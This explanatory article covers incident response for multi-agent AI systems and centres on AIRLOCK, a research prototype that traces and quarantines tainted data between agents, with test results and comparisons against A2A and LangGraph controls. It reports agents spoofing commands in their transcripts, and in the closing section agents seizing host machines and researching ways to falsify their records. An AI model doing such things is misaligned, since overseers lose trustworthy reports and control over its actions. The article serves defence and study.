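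Responders should compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent couldn't edit, such as the network plugin's log and the database's log, because agents sometimes falsify their transcripts. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained spoofed passages, where an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The spoofing was small in scale, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

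Responders need to trace who received the reader's output to find what else the attack may have affected. Suppose the malicious PDF arrived at 10:00 and the responders isolated the reader at 14:00. The database contains 40 summaries from those four hours, and the gateway's log shows that staff assistants opened six of them. The company should withdraw all 40, examine the conversations that used the six, and check what those assistants wrote or requested afterwards. It can identify those conversations only if the gateway logs which summary each assistant opened.

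If responders delete a pod that Kubernetes manages, Kubernetes creates another from the same definition, with the same flaw. AWS therefore recommends deploying a fixed replacement before deleting the vulnerable workload. The final tests should confirm that the route the intruder used is blocked and that every revoked credential is rejected.

### How AIRLOCK traces bad data

Tracing by hand is slow, and other agents may act on the bad data in the meantime. Zhan and colleagues' AIRLOCK, published in November 2026, automates the tracing. It records what agents have read in a graph, which shows actual events rather than the possible ones in a blast-radius graph. Each task, message or file is a node, and an edge runs from u to v if v used something u produced. Edges also connect successive turns that share a memory.

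When an alert identifies a faulty output, AIRLOCK marks it as tainted and follows the edges forward. A node v becomes tainted if it used something from a tainted node u at or after the time u became tainted:

time u became tainted ≤ time v used u's output

The timing prevents AIRLOCK from stopping work finished before the error appeared. If an assistant read a file at 9:00 and the file became corrupted at 9:05, the assistant isn't tainted unless it reads the file again, say at 9:10.

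AIRLOCK then has two levels of containment. **Full quarantine**, the default, pauses every tainted task and blocks its outputs and pending actions. The **optimised cut** looks for the least disruptive set of restrictions that separates tainted work from every protected action, which is an action that the operator has said bad data must never cause. If C is the set of restrictions and c(a) is the estimated disruption from restriction a, it minimises

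Σ c(a), over every a in C

while leaving no path from tainted work to a protected action. A restriction counts only if it can take effect in time. By default, AIRLOCK allows 50 milliseconds for planning and 400 for delivery, so it wouldn't rely on a new restriction to stop an action due in less than 0.45 seconds.

### The smart-home example

In the smart-home test described earlier, the assistant had already read the corrupted schedule when the late alert arrived, and 13 faulty lamp commands were still to come. Cancelling the commands already in the queue would have achieved almost nothing, because the assistant hadn't yet issued most of the 13 faulty ones.

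In the median run, the first faulty command arrived 7.6 seconds after the alert, which left AIRLOCK plenty of time to trace the path from the schedule to the assistant's memory and then to its future lamp commands.

Full quarantine paused the assistant, which stopped both its lamp commands and its answers. The optimised cut removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp and let it keep answering. In both cases, the unrelated automation agent kept controlling its own two devices. Blocking every device command would also have protected the lamp, but it would have stopped the automation agent's commands too.

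The optimised cut looks worse once the assistant's answers are counted. The assistant's memory still contained the bad schedule, and it gave about 33 tainted answers per run. The researchers had classified answers as unprotected, so AIRLOCK worked as designed. For the example company, a wrong answer about a supplier could be harmful, so full quarantine would probably be safer until somebody had cleaned the assistant's memory.

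Zhan and colleagues also built a physical version with three meeting rooms and a lobby, and ran it 161 times with six combinations of language models. In every run with a corrupted calendar booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. After the alert, both levels of AIRLOCK prevented all the wrong lamp commands and announcements. When the error began with the main planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered. The optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only one question concerned the corrupted room.

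### Comparison with existing controls

The evaluation includes 1,832 runs on a two-computer testbed, in addition to the 161 physical runs and 24,266 simulations. One set of experiments compared AIRLOCK with the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph on faults that spread through agents' outputs. A run counted as clean if bad data caused no protected action after the alert.

| Control | Clean runs | Unaffected work kept without repeating it (median) |
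| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Returning LangGraph to an earlier state worked cleanly, but it repeated 25 external actions, which is harmless when the action is switching on a lamp but not when it is making a payment.

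The two AIRLOCK levels were closer than their medians suggest, and the difference in these runs could easily be due to chance. Under much heavier spread, the optimised cut kept all the unaffected work, while full quarantine kept 54%. The testbed agents mostly followed fixed plans instead of using language models, which made the comparison fair but made the agents more predictable than real ones.

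AIRLOCK failed when Zhan and colleagues increased the number of agents to 63. Its central log fell up to about 90 seconds behind in typical runs, and only one of 22 runs was clean. AIRLOCK never wrongly reported a fault as contained, but many faulty actions had already happened by the time it detected them. The researchers consider the prototype suitable for roughly ten agents on three machines.

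### What AIRLOCK takes for granted

AIRLOCK can't contain a fault until an alert has fired, and the alert should identify the source. In 36 runs, AIRLOCK and two simplified versions of it received only a later symptom, and every time they started from that symptom instead of the source. They still contained the fault in 27 runs, but in the other nine they missed branches that the source had also affected.

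AIRLOCK can block only the messages and actions that pass through its controls, so it can't block a command sent directly to a device. The software on each host must also be trustworthy, because it records what agents read and enforces the restrictions.

Zhan and colleagues use the OpenAI incident as an opening example of spread between agents, but it doesn't fit their assumption that agents won't try to evade AIRLOCK. The agents in that incident gained control of host machines and researched ways to falsify their own records. AIRLOCK would work much better against the example company's false summaries than against an intruder who already controlled the host.
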